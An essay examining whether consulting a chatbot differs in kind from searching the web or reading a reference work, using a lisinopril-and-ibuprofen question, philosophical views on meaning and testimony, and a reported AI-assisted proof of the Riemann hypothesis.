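# Is using a chatbot different in kind from searching the web or consulting a reference book?

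## The three tools compared, and what a difference in kind would be

People use reference works, search engines and chatbots to find things out. A reference work is a fixed text, such as an encyclopedia or a drug handbook, and named people or an institution are responsible for its contents. A search engine is a service that indexes web pages and returns a ranked list of links to them. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model that a company offers for people to converse with in writing or speech, often with web search and memory added. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can therefore write new text.

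Chatbots have quickly taken over some of the work of search engines and reference books. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports a survey in which 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the previous week, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024. These users also say they use search engines less. In the United States, 42% of adults at least sometimes use a chatbot to search for information, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*. In the same survey of 5,119 people, about half of American adults did not use chatbots at all (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Looking things up accounts for one in five consumer messages to ChatGPT, about the same share as writing (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Data*).

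Some people see the chatbot as the latest tool for finding what others have written, after print, libraries and search. Others think it puts users in a new relationship with the source, because it converses fluently and responds to what they have just said. This disagreement matters most when an answer is wrong, because it affects what the user was entitled to conclude from the answer and who is responsible for the error. It concerns requests for information, roughly what OpenAI classes as "asking" when it sorts ChatGPT messages into asking, doing and expressing. Using a chatbot for companionship or to carry out tasks raises separate questions.

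### One question put to three tools

Suppose someone takes lisinopril, a common tablet for high blood pressure. Her knees hurt, and she wants to know whether she may also take ibuprofen.

She could open a reference work, such as the official US label for her tablets. One repackaging firm's version is RemedyRepack's *LISINOPRIL tablets, for oral use* (2026). Its section 7.3 covers non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), which include ibuprofen. Taking these drugs with lisinopril may worsen kidney function, in some cases causing acute kidney failure, in patients who are elderly, are short of fluid (including those on diuretics, which make the body pass more water) or already have poor kidney function. The damage is usually reversible, and the label instructs doctors to check kidney function periodically. NSAIDs may also weaken lisinopril's effect on blood pressure, though the label's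 evidence for this is modest. In a study of 36 patients, lisinopril lowered blood pressure less when they also took indomethacin, another NSAID, but the difference was not statistically significant.

*Lisinopril*, the British National Health Service's guidance for patients, covers the same subject in one line. It lists "painkillers, such as ibuprofen" among the medicines that "may not mix well" with the drug, and advises patients to tell their doctor what else they take.

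People wrote and checked both texts before the patient had her question, and everyone who opens the same version reads the same words. The label is version 14, dated 9 February 2026. The NHS last reviewed its page on 4 February 2026 and plans to review it again by February 2029. The label also names the firm behind it and gives telephone numbers for reporting suspected reactions to the manufacturer or to the Food and Drug Administration, the US drug regulator. The patient has to apply both texts to her own case. She has to know that ibuprofen is an NSAID, since the label's warning covers NSAIDs as a group without naming ibuprofen, and she has to judge whether she counts as elderly or short of fluid.

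Or she could type the question into a search engine. Google describes its service in three stages. In crawling, automated programs follow links from page to page and download what they find. In indexing, software analyses each page, groups near-duplicates, picks the most representative one and may store the result in a large database. In serving, the system finds pages in that index that match the query and ranks them by hundreds of factors, which can include the user's location, language and device. A search for bicycle repair shops brings up different results in Paris and in Hong Kong. The engine's ranking matters a great deal, since few people read far down the list, but other people made the pages it ranks.

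Those pages do not all agree on this question. One possible result is Doctronic's *Can You Take Ibuprofen with Lisinopril?*, a commercial page that opens with "Yes", urges caution, and calls short-term use at standard doses "generally considered acceptable for most people". Its tone is much more relaxed than the NHS's. A patient who sees both links can at least notice that they differ, that one comes from a public health service and the other from a company, and that the company's page names the doctor who reviewed it.

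A chatbot in its plain form writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, without fetching any page. Given all the text so far, the language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually from among the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. The chatbot generates the patient's answer only when she asks for it, and another patient who types the same question may get different sentences.

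The probabilities come from training, which has roughly two rounds. The developers first run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust it wherever it predicts the next token badly. This makes it good at continuing documents, but not yet good at answering questions. They then train it further, partly on people's judgments of which of several replies is better, so that replies like the preferred ones become more probable.

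A second program surrounds the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls it the harness. It builds the prompt (the *x* above), keeps track of the state of the exchange and calls outside tools. The model itself retains nothing between replies. It can seem to remember because the harness puts the earlier conversation back into the prompt every time.

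One of the outside tools may be web search. The harness sends off a query, collects text from some of the pages that come back and adds it to the prompt, which is called retrieval. The model then predicts a reply from that prompt, and the product usually shows links to the pages. If the NHS page is among those retrieved, the reply will probably follow it, but the procedure doesn't guarantee this.

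### "But I only take it once a week"

The patient now has some kind of answer, but it doesn't quite fit her situation. She takes ibuprofen on Sundays, after a long walk, and doesn't know whether the warning still applies.

Neither Section 7.3 of the label nor the NHS page covers how often a patient takes the NSAID. A fixed text can answer a follow-up question only if its writers foresaw it. An earlier NHS page, *Taking lisinopril with other medicines and herbal supplements*, asked patients to tell their doctor about ibuprofen, indomethacin or aspirin, but made an exception for low-dose aspirin (75 mg a day) as safe with lisinopril. Presumably its writers knew that many people on blood pressure tablets also take a daily aspirin, but the page made no similar exception for ibuprofen taken weekly.

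The search engine does a little better. "But I only take it once a week" is a poor query by itself because it mentions neither drug. Engines may use recent searches to adjust their results, but a user who wants to be sure will retype the whole question, including lisinopril, ibuprofen and "once a week". The result is still a list of pages written by people for general readers, though some may address her case. Doctronic's page, for example, distinguishes short-term use from regular or high-dose use.

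Only the chatbot can respond to the remark as she meant it. The new prompt contains her first question, the first reply and the remark, so the context shows what "it" refers to, and the most probable continuation is a reply about weekly ibuprofen in someone on lisinopril. A sensible reply might be that occasional use is less of a worry than daily use, that her age, her kidneys and any diuretics still matter, and that a pharmacist can settle the question. But the sentence about occasional use cannot have come from section 7.3 or the NHS page, because neither mentions occasional use. It may rest on other texts from training or retrieval, or only on what usually follows in writing of this kind, and its wording would look much the same either way. The chatbot is therefore most useful to her where she can no longer check its reply against the official text.

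A person behind a pharmacy counter can also take the remark as she meant it. HEARTe, a Scottish training course for health staff, includes a scripted scene in which a customer, Evelyn, asks for the strongest ibuprofen in the shop, also for sore knees. The assistant asks what other medicines she takes, and Evelyn mentions blood pressure tablets that she had not thought to bring up. They are amlodipine and ramipril, and ramipril is in the same class as lisinopril. The assistant goes to the pharmacist, who turns down the request, explains that ibuprofen might raise Evelyn's blood pressure and suggests paracetamol.

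The human sources give different advice: check the kidneys (the label), tell your doctor (the NHS), yes with caution (Doctronic), and no (the pharmacist in the script). They don't flatly contradict each other, since they address different readers and weigh caution differently. But a patient who consults several of them will see that they differ, whereas a chatbot normally gives her a single reply, which may not mention the differences. Encyclopedias also condense disagreement into one article, but an editor decided how to condense it and can defend that decision.

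### Mixed products and the human librarian

Few people now use a pure book, a pure search engine or a pure chatbot. Many search engines place an AI summary, an answer written by a language model, above the links or instead of them. Across the countries in Simon's survey, 57% of respondents had seen or used such answers in the previous week. Gottfried and colleagues found that six in ten US adults say they read them, and another one in ten are not sure whether they have. For that last group, searching the web and reading a model's text are already hard to tell apart. Chatbots also search the web and show links. Any claim that chatbots do something search engines do not has to hold for both kinds of hybrid.

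The hybrids also help the argument because they separate features that the plain chatbot combines, as does the human librarian. A good librarian asks what the reader wants to know, finds the drug label, and on hearing "only once a week" looks for a better text or sends the reader to a pharmacist. The reader and librarian have a conversation, with follow-up questions, about text that somebody else wrote earlier.

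| | When the words come into being | Links or references | A follow-up such as "only once a week" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference work | Before the question | Sometimes | Only if the writers foresaw it |
| Search engine | Before the question | Always; they are the result | As a new query |
| AI summary | On demand | Usually | In some products |
| Chatbot without web search | On demand | From training alone, if any | Yes |
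| Chatbot with web search | On demand | Usually | Yes |
| Human librarian | Mostly before the question | Yes | Yes |

If people are troubled by chatbots because no one wrote the answer beforehand, AI summaries should trouble them equally, with or without a conversation. Those who object to the conversation itself need to explain how it differs from asking a librarian, which is a widely accepted way to use a library. A critic could coherently reply that the problem is the combination of conversation and text that no one wrote beforehand, but that claim needs its own argument.

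### What "different in kind" could be said of

The phrase "different in kind" can apply to the tool, to the user's position towards it, or to its effects. People who argue about chatbots often switch between these meanings.

A chatbot composes a new text for each request, so hardly anyone disputes that it works differently from a book or a list of links. But little follows from this about whether using one is different in kind. An online encyclopedia and a printed one rely on entirely different machinery, yet a reader may draw the same conclusions from an article in either.

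The user's position depends on what she may conclude from an answer and whom she can turn to if it is wrong. She may conclude from the label's sentence about NSAIDs that a firm has put its name to the warning in a document that a regulator oversees. She may conclude from the Doctronic page that a company published it and a named doctor reviewed it. It is harder to say what she may conclude from a chatbot's sentence about weekly ibuprofen, and most of the serious disagreement is about this.

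Effects are what people come to believe, remember and do. They can be very large without any change in position. Search engines made looking things up so much faster than a card catalogue did that people began to check things they would once have left unchecked, but what a reader could conclude from any given page stayed the same. Position can also change while the effects stay the same. The patient might take the same single tablet on Sunday whichever tool she had used.

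The most useful definition of a difference in kind is one that changes what a user may infer from an answer or whom the user may hold to account, and not only how fast or convenient the tool is. Someone who thinks that a big enough effect is a difference in kind will find this too narrow. But a person reading an answer needs to know how to treat it, and she can't learn that from the size of a social trend. Effects still count as evidence. If people believe a sentence more readily because they read it in a conversation, they may be inferring more from it than is justified.

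Three checks follow for any feature that someone puts forward as the thing that sets chatbots apart.

1. Does the feature change what the user may infer, or whom the user may hold to account?
2. Does it hold in ordinary use, and not only in badly designed products?
3. Is it absent from books and from search?

A difference in speed fails the first check. Error as such fails the third, although critics of language models often go no further than pointing out false statements. Drug handbooks contain misprints too, and the web contains much worse. A narrower claim, about how predictable the errors are, may survive. Isaac Wink, a research data librarian at the University of Kentucky, points out that a pocket calculator goes wrong in consistent ways, such as rounding, which a user can learn to allow for, while a language model's errors are much less predictable. He adds that people normally sort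 their human sources by subject. He trusts a friend who worked in a bike shop about bicycles, but is warier of the same friend on other matters. This sorting is harder with a single system that covers every subject. If he is right, a good answer about bicycles is weaker evidence about the next answer than users suppose, which bears on the first check.

The second check depends on the date. In 2024, Wink also argued that a language model is unlike a search engine because Google typically gives sources for its information, though he noted that companies were already combining the two. Many chatbots now retrieve pages and show links, so answers in ordinary use don't always lack sources, but how much the links help is a separate question.

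The follow-up about Sundays does well on two of the checks. Every mainstream chatbot responds to remarks in context in normal use, and neither a book nor a list of links can do this. The librarian can, so the feature is new only among tools, which if anything supports the view that a chatbot is more like a conversation partner than a book. The follow-up passes the first check only if a reply written for one patient entitles her to conclude something that a general text would not.

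### The tool view and the interlocutor view

On the tool view, a chatbot is another way to reach information people have produced, like print, libraries and search. In *AI as a Fuzzy Library*, Cecil (2026) compares asking a language model to searching a library. Typing "How do LLMs work?" into a university library's search page returns a list of books and articles, and putting the same question to a language model trained on that library returns a fuzzy version of the list. Cecil offers this comparison as a corrective to phrases like "Claude says", which risk implying more reasoning and trustworthiness than the program has. An older Google page similarly likens the company's search index to a library larger than all the world's libraries together. Much reported use fits the tool view. In Simon's figures for six countries, 24% of respondents had used AI in the previous week to research a topic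 and 18% to answer a factual question, both things people have long done with search engines.

The interlocutor view holds that conversing with a chatbot creates a relationship unlike that with a book or a search engine, whether or not the chatbot has a mind. People who hold this view need not think the machine understands, because the claim is about what happens to a person who asks a question, gets a reply fitted to her own words, objects and gets another. Survey answers lend this some support. Asked why they use AI, 56% of Simon's respondents chose the interactivity of plain language, compared with 64% who chose speed and ease and 21% who said they get more reliable information from it. Among people who get news from chatbots, asking follow-up questions is the most common use, at 42% across 45 markets, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains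 low*.

None of these figures shows which of the two views is right. A defender of the tool view can describe follow-up questions as a better search box, and people's reasons for choosing a tool are weak evidence of how they treat its output. In Simon's survey, few respondents chose AI for its reliability, yet 75% of those who had used it to answer factual questions trusted the answers, which is hard to explain with any simple account. Wink rejects both views, denying that a language model is like a search engine or like a human source. He also argues that trusting any source means believing that someone has checked its information against the world, and that nobody had done this for ChatGPT's output.

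## Whether a chatbot only passes on what people have written

A language model learns from text that people wrote. If it only passes that text on in a more convenient order, reading a chatbot's answer is much like reading in a library, and the tool view is right. But perhaps nobody had written the sentence about weekly ibuprofen before the chatbot did, and in 2026 AI systems found mathematical proofs that nobody had written either. Defenders of the tool view have to explain how a machine can pass on something that nobody had written, or why the novelty doesn't matter.

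### Libraries, market prices and lossy summaries

In the best-known version of the tool view, the psychologist Alison Gopnik calls language models a "cultural technology", like the library or the printing press. Every technology is cultural in the weak sense that people learn it from one another. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, the statistician Shalizi (2025) reserves the phrase for technologies that change how culture is passed on, as writing and sound recording did.

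Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, also compare language models with markets, bureaucracies and elections. Library catalogues and search engines help people find what others have written. Markets also turn scattered information into something new. A baker buying flour doesn't need to know about harvests, fuel costs or foreign demand, because the price already reflects them. On this account, language models do something similar with text. They summarise a body of writing too large for anyone to read and let people rework it, for example by turning ornate prose into plain language.

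Farrell and colleagues call such summaries lossy, meaning incomplete, selective and uninvertible. "Uninvertible" means that nobody can work out from the summary exactly what went into it. A reader can't tell from a chatbot's reply which pages it drew on, just as the baker can't tell from the price of flour which harvests affected it. The writer Ted Chiang made the same point by comparing ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG, an image file that saves space by discarding detail.

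What gets discarded matters. *AI as social technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) gives an example from nineteenth-century Chicago, where traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers wouldn't have to inspect each load. The owners of the grain elevators, who bought from farmers, learned to mix just enough good grain into a poor batch to lift it into a better grade. The farmers felt cheated but had trouble arguing with a system that looked purely technical. A language model mostly loses what is rare. Training it for good average performance means accepting worse performance in unusual situations, including those of small groups and "anything genuinely novel", and the model may give no sign that it has reached such a case. A patient taking lisinopril who has an uncommon kidney condition would therefore get a less reliable reply than a typical patient, though it would sound just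 as confident.

Farrell and Shalizi also argue that the feeling of talking with a machine is an illusion, because the model connects its users with the people who wrote its training text. Someone who asks for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's replies during training. On this account, the patient with sore knees is dealing with the writers of drug leaflets and probably with strangers who once posted about their own knees. The patient can't trace this connection, but researchers with access to the model and its training text can trace part of it by estimating how much each document influenced a given reply.

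Shalizi (2026), in the March talk *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, grants that models produce text they could never have memorised. They can do this because they have learned formulas, such as the standard plan of a scientific paper or the usual plot turns of a folk tale. They also treat similar contexts alike, so even a prompt nobody has typed before leads to a sensible response. Shalizi borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to a living individual and dies with that person, and intellect, the shared stock that intelligent people leave behind. The alphabet is part of intellect, since millions of people can use it who could never have invented it. In Shalizi's view, language models mechanise intellect and have no intelligence of their own.

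This position makes two claims, and one can be true without the other. The first is that the information comes from other people. The second is about what the machine lacks. Shalizi denies that language models have beliefs, desires or intentions, or even the kind of goal a thermostat has.

### How a new sentence can inherit its meaning

Lederman and Mahowald combine the two claims in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) and call the resulting view bibliotechnism. They then ask whether a bibliotechnist can explain why a chatbot's sentences appear to mean something.

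The difficulty comes from a distinction between basic and derivative meaning. Lederman and Mahowald stipulate that only an agent, something with beliefs, desires and intentions, can produce words with basic meaning. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the name refers to the poet in this basic way. In a printed copy of the biography, the name refers to him derivatively, because a chain of causes leads from the copy back to what the biographer wrote. The name would still refer to Shakespeare if nobody supervised the copying, for example if a page blew into a faulty photocopier and was copied by accident.

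A bibliotechnist must hold that everything a chatbot writes gets its meaning the way a photocopy does, from the original. But most of what a chatbot writes isn't a copy of anything. Lederman and Mahowald approach this problem by considering a series of simpler machines.

The crudest text generator picks single words at random from its training text and prints them in a row. Each word is a copy, so "Shakespeare" still refers to the poet. The output is nearly always gibberish. Very rarely, it will be a sentence such as "Shakespeare was born in 1564", and Lederman and Mahowald judge that even then the sentence as a whole means nothing. The words have inherited their meanings from the training text, but their order is due to chance.

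A machine that chooses each word based on the previous 999 reproduces long stretches of its training text, so its sentences mean what the originals meant. The case is less clear for a machine that chooses each word based on only the previous word. It might print "Shakespeare wrote plays" because "wrote" often follows "Shakespeare" and "plays" often follows "wrote". Only the verb connects "plays" to "Shakespeare", and Lederman and Mahowald think that longer sentences made this way probably mean nothing.

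Lederman and Mahowald's next device replaces each name in a sentence with a name drawn at random. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might produce "Plato was born in 1564". This is false, and possibly nobody had ever thought it before, yet it plainly means something. The random-word machine gets its word order by luck, whereas the name-swapper reliably keeps the structure of the input sentence. They call this causal sensitivity to a feature of the input. Their rough test for it is whether the output would reliably have the feature if the input had it, and reliably lack the feature if the input lacked it.

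The feature that matters for Lederman and Mahowald is intelligibility, meaning that somebody could understand the string by the conventions of the language. Grammar isn't enough, because a perfectly grammatical sentence can be nonsense, as in "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail". Modern language models appear to meet this standard, since nearly everything they write is intelligible, and a model trained on gibberish would write gibberish. Their individual words therefore inherit meaning from the training text, and their sentences inherit what Lederman and Mahowald call the "glue" that holds the words together.

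This seems to me the wrong place to look for a fatal flaw in the tool view.

Novel wording doesn't by itself refute the view that a chatbot only passes on what people have written. But even if a chatbot's sentences get their meaning from human writing, a person looking something up also needs them to be true. A sentence can get its meaning this way and still be false, as with "Shakespeare was born in 2023."

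The two-part test is equally useful for claims. If the training text had overwhelmingly put Shakespeare's birth in 1574, a chatbot would almost certainly give 1574. With a well-documented fact, the model passes on the claim as well as the words. With advice about taking ibuprofen once a week, it may pass on only how such advice usually sounds, whereas in a library someone has at least written each sentence as it stands.

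### New names for new things

Lederman and Mahowald think bibliotechnism can account for new sentences, but they are less sure it can account for new names. They asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to choose a real historical figure, invent a name for that person and describe them under it. The model wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but nobody in the training text had used it for him, so its reference can't have come from that text.

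In their second and clearer example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts, and uses those names to describe it. The parts did not exist until the model drew them, so no earlier writer could have referred to them.

On a standard theory, a new name gets its reference from somebody's intention to use it for a particular thing. If the model has no intentions, a bibliotechnist must find a human who does. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

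- **The people who rated replies in training.** Models without this training also produce text that seems meaningful, and Lederman and Mahowald expect them to manage the naming task well enough.
- **The builders.** A thermometer can display a temperature nobody has ever thought about, thanks to its maker's general intention. But suppose one team builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another builds the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second team's model could produce meaningful names.
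- **The person who wrote the prompt.** A random generator might happen to produce the same prompt, and the new name would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
- **The reader.** This is the most promising candidate, but it lets in too much. Imagine a frog that has evolved to make a sound like "rain" only on nights before rain. A listener could learn about the weather from it, but the frog has not used an English word.

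The alternative is to accept that the model has intentions. This is easier than it sounds for interpretationists, who follow the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. They hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation of this sort is easy to use and gives accurate predictions in many situations. For example, we can predict that a friend will go to a café by supposing that she wants coffee and believes the café sells it, and nobody could predict this from atomic physics. Supposing that an apple wants to reach the ground is a poor explanation of its fall, because the theory of gravity lets us predict far more.

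Lederman and Mahowald illustrate how this might apply to language models with an imaginary professor of French history called Lu. Given only Lu's profession, a model may write that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. One could in principle explain this through billions of learned numbers, but it is much easier to suppose that the model has general beliefs about professors and believes Lu is one. Even if the model makes up a post at Harvard for Lu, the supposition can help predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. If the model's answers contradicted each other on every subject, the supposition would be useless, and interpretationists would drop it.

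New names seem to weaken the tool view only somewhat. Lederman and Mahowald conclude only that such names provide some evidence of beliefs and intentions, and they have some sympathy for the bibliotechnist reply that "Marion Starlight" refers to nobody. The argument that the prompt-writer doesn't determine whom the name refers to also relies on a random prompt, whereas in ordinary use a person asks for the name and knows what it is for.

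Interpretationist belief would not help the patient much. If the model believes in this sense that occasional ibuprofen carries little risk, she may expect a similar answer when she rephrases her question. But to conclude that the answer is true, she would also need to know that the model's beliefs about medicines are usually right, just as she would need to know this about a friend's. Having such beliefs also would not settle whether the model is telling her anything.

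### The claim that the output means nothing

Some critics deny that a language model's output means anything at all. Lederman and Mahowald trace one route to this view to a 2020 paper by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. People use words to talk about things, and a listener has to work out what a speaker intends. Bender and Koller argue that a model trained only on text has never perceived those things, so it cannot learn the speakers' intentions and does not understand the language. It is natural to infer that such a model can't produce meaningful text either, though this is a further step.

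One reply appeals to shared language use. Nobody alive has met Shakespeare, yet people refer to him because they belong to a community whose use of the name goes back to the man himself. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen therefore suggest that the question is whether language models belong to our speech community. This makes perception less important, but it is hard to say whether a model belongs. Lederman and Mahowald's photocopier example offers a way to avoid that question, since a photocopier belongs to no community and its copies still refer.

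Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reply differently, arguing that meaning lies in the relations among concepts. On their view, much of what "ibuprofen" means comes from its connections with words such as "painkiller", "kidney" and "tablet", and language models clearly capture many such connections. Their reply is more convincing for some words, such as "prime number", than for others, such as "sore".

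Lederman and Mahowald also mention a middle position, without adopting it. Smoke means fire even though smoke isn't language, and a chatbot's output may likewise have meaning only as a natural sign of something else. Defenders of this position have to say what the output is a sign of, and the answer isn't obvious.

This dispute matters less than one might expect to someone looking things up. A frog's croak has no linguistic meaning, yet a listener who knows the frog's habits can learn from it that rain is coming. The sentence "Plato was born in 1564" is meaningful, but nobody can learn Plato's date of birth from it. So even if one side were proved entirely right, that would not settle what a patient may conclude from the answer she gets.

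### The Riemann hypothesis

The argument about new names depends on intuitions about odd cases. Mathematics provides a firmer test of whether language models only pass on what people have written, because it is usually clear whether anyone had proved a theorem before.

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture about prime numbers that became perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives an accessible version. Pretend that each whole number x above 1 has a chance of 1/ln(x) of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these chances gives a predicted number of primes up to n:

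1/ln(2) + 1/ln(3) + … + 1/ln(n)

According to the hypothesis, the true count never differs from the prediction by much more than √n (logarithmic factors aside). For n = 100, the prediction is about 30, the true count is 25, and √n is 10. Mathematicians have known since 1896 that the count grows like n/ln(n), but no one could rule out much larger deviations.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The communities around Lean and its shared library of mathematics, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that two independent tools confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis as Mathlib already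 stated it, and that several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

Lederman and Mahowald describe cultural technologies as ones that "simply transmit information which already existed". If the tool view is that chatbots do only this, the proof refutes it, unless everything new in the proof came from Alpöge.

Some of what was new in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis certainly came from the mathematician, Levent Alpöge. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, the AI critic Marcus (2026) stresses that an exceptionally talented mathematician guided the work for months and that current AI could not have done it alone. But Alpöge himself credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Torres also cites a *Quanta Magazine*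 report that contrasts Alpöge's months of work with OpenAI's release of 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt. It is hard to credit the person who typed the prompt with everything new in those results.

Marcus also wrote that he had heard of no new techniques or concepts in the proof, but this was two days after the release, when hardly anyone had had time to study it. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. This fits the tool view quite well, since people developed the mathematics it uses. But human mathematicians also build new proofs largely from old ones, and nobody says they only pass on what others have written.

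### What the tool view can keep

The proof weakens Shalizi's version of the tool view most. Shalizi said in the March 2026 talk that generative AI "is not original, creative, problem-solving intelligence", but a language model has now helped solve a famous problem. One can still dispute the word "intelligence".

Farrell and Shalizi's warning about novelty needs only a qualification. A model that does badly on most new problems can still find a proof if something catches its failures, as the proof checker Lean does by rejecting any step that doesn't follow. Their statistical point may hold for the single unchecked reply that most people get.

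The central thesis of Farrell and colleagues holds up best, because they never claimed that models produce nothing new. Their best defence is the comparison with markets. No trader knows the price of wheat before trading starts. The price depends on what many people know and goes beyond what any of them knows, but nobody needs to credit the market with a mind. A language model could likewise combine the work of thousands of mathematicians into a proof that none of them had. In their 2025 paper, Farrell and colleagues even suggested using models to find connections across human knowledge that no individual could see. Shalizi was more cautious at the time. He wrote in a footnote to his essay that markets and scientific disciplines achieve feats beyond any individual mind, and that if large models did too, he had no idea what those feats might be, adding "Maybe we'll find out".

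Some mathematicians have made a similar case. In *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, written two months before the Riemann proof, Guillen (2026) imagines waking up to find that a model's output has settled the Riemann hypothesis. He argues that mathematicians should take communal pride in a novel idea from a model. As support, he points to a September breakthrough on the equations of fluid flow by Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, for which Buckmaster gave considerable credit to the ideas of two other mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

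This is a good reply, but if "passing on what people have written" covers a new proof built from old mathematics, it also covers most of what human authors do. Defenders then can't use it to group a chatbot with the library rather than with the people who write the books. They have to rely on their other claim, that the model has no beliefs or intentions, and the proof doesn't settle that. An interpretationist will say that the easiest way to make sense of months of work with Claude is to suppose that it was trying to prove something, while Shalizi will say that it was producing the kind of text that follows a description of someone trying.

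A second weakness of the market comparison is that it assumes everything in the model comes from people. Shalizi notes that developers can train a model away from the patterns of its original text. A model rewarded whenever its proofs pass an automated checker would learn from the checker's verdicts, which nobody wrote. To that extent, its output would not be a summary of human culture.

Producing something new doesn't necessarily require understanding. Aaronson's title makes ironic use of "stochastic parrots", a dismissive label for language models from 2021, but a parrot that proves the Riemann hypothesis doesn't necessarily understand it. If understanding means being able to use ideas successfully across many problems, the proof is strong evidence of it. If understanding requires perceptual contact with the things discussed, as in Bender and Koller's argument, prime numbers are a poor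 test, because nobody has perceived one. Piantadosi and Hill's account, on which meaning lies in relations among concepts, fits mathematics better than it fits sore knees, so success with primes may not carry over to other subjects. Consciousness is a separate question. Lederman and Mahowald take seriously the case that language models have beliefs, and point out that on many views spiders and fish have them too, but they doubt that the models are conscious.

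Mathematicians do not yet understand the AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the written version at about 60,000 pages, after Alpöge admitted that his earlier figure of 250,000 was a joke. Aaronson expects that mathematicians will need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves. This is an unusual kind of cultural transmission, because people have received the result before understanding the reasons for it. The economist Campante (2026), in *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, argues that experts who can work out what the AI has done may therefore become more valuable.

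In *AI is turning math into a science*, Cutts (2026) suggests that mathematicians used to be telescope and astronomer in one, and that AI is separating the two roles. For people who see chatbots as tools, a telescope may be a better comparison than a library. A telescope is a tool, but it doesn't pass on what people have written. Someone who thinks of chatbots this way can accept every new proof without crediting the machine with a mind, but they give up the idea that a chatbot's answer is always something people already knew.

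The patient was relying on that idea. A sentence in a reference book has an author, but if a chatbot composes the sentence about weekly ibuprofen, she can't even infer that anyone has ever believed it. Mathematicians can accept a proof that no person wrote because the proof-checking program Lean has verified it. Marcus observes that such formal checking is straightforward in mathematics and difficult elsewhere, and nothing like it exists for advice about taking ibuprofen once a week.

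## Whether anyone is telling the user something

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, written around 370 BC, Socrates complains that texts can't answer questions (Fowler's translation, 1914). He compares them to painted figures, which look alive but stay silent when questioned. Written words, if a reader asks about them, "always say only one and the same thing". He adds that a text reaches every reader alike, whether or not it suits them, and that when someone attacks it unfairly, it "always needs its father to help it".

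The complaint fits the patient's drug label well. If she wants to know about Sundays, she can only reread the passage on NSAIDs. A chatbot will rephrase its answer, defend it or take it back. But the remark about the father still applies to the chatbot. A firm takes responsibility for the label. If the patient challenges the chatbot's sentence about occasional ibuprofen, she gets more text from the same process, and it isn't obvious that anyone takes responsibility for either reply.

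The user asked about ibuprofen because she didn't know the answer, so she doesn't know whether the sentence she gets is true. Often her best evidence is who is speaking and what they would lose by being wrong. Socrates' reason for not caring who is speaking applies only once she knows the sentence is true. He teases Phaedrus for wanting to know the speaker, and says people once listened happily to "an oak or a rock, provided only it spoke the truth".

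### Informants and mere sources

The philosopher Edward Craig distinguishes informants, who tell people things, from sources of information, which people can work things out from. A guest who says "It's raining" is an informant, while one who comes in wet and shaking an umbrella is a source of information. Craig ties the concept of knowledge to informants. This fits the way we talk, since we say that the guest knows it is raining but not that a barometer does. Miranda Fricker, in *Group Testimony?*, considers the distinction deeply significant for understanding testimony. Elsewhere she points out that a person can be either an informant or a source, but an object can only be a source.

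We treat instruments and informants very differently. Petruzella (2025) observes in *The Inconsistency Critique* that we check whether a thermometer is calibrated, not whether it is honest. A patient talking to an informant, such as a pharmacist, can ask how he knows, object that she takes the tablet only once a week, and accept a correction if he thinks again. She can also wonder whether he is sincere or just wants to sell her something, and blame him if he was careless.

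A reference work contains the testimony of its authors and editors, though the reader can't question them on the spot. That testimony may not come from any one person. Fricker asks whether committees, news teams and Wikipedia ever testify as groups, or are only sources of information. A drug label is one of the easier cases, since a firm issues it under its own name. It is less clear who is telling the reader what in a Wikipedia article that hundreds of volunteers have edited.

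A search engine mostly points to other people's testimony. Its ranking suggests that a page is relevant, but the search company doesn't claim that the page is true. When the patient clicks a link, the website's owner is the one telling her something. Library catalogues work the same way. In *Did you mean..?*, the librarian Rundle (2025) quotes a colleague, Mita Williams, who notes that a catalogue doesn't indicate which books are true or good.

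A chatbot's answer looks like an informant's. It is a complete sentence, addressed to the user and about her question, and it doesn't point to another page as a link does. Philosophers disagree about what she is doing when she believes it.

### An instrument, a testifier or something else

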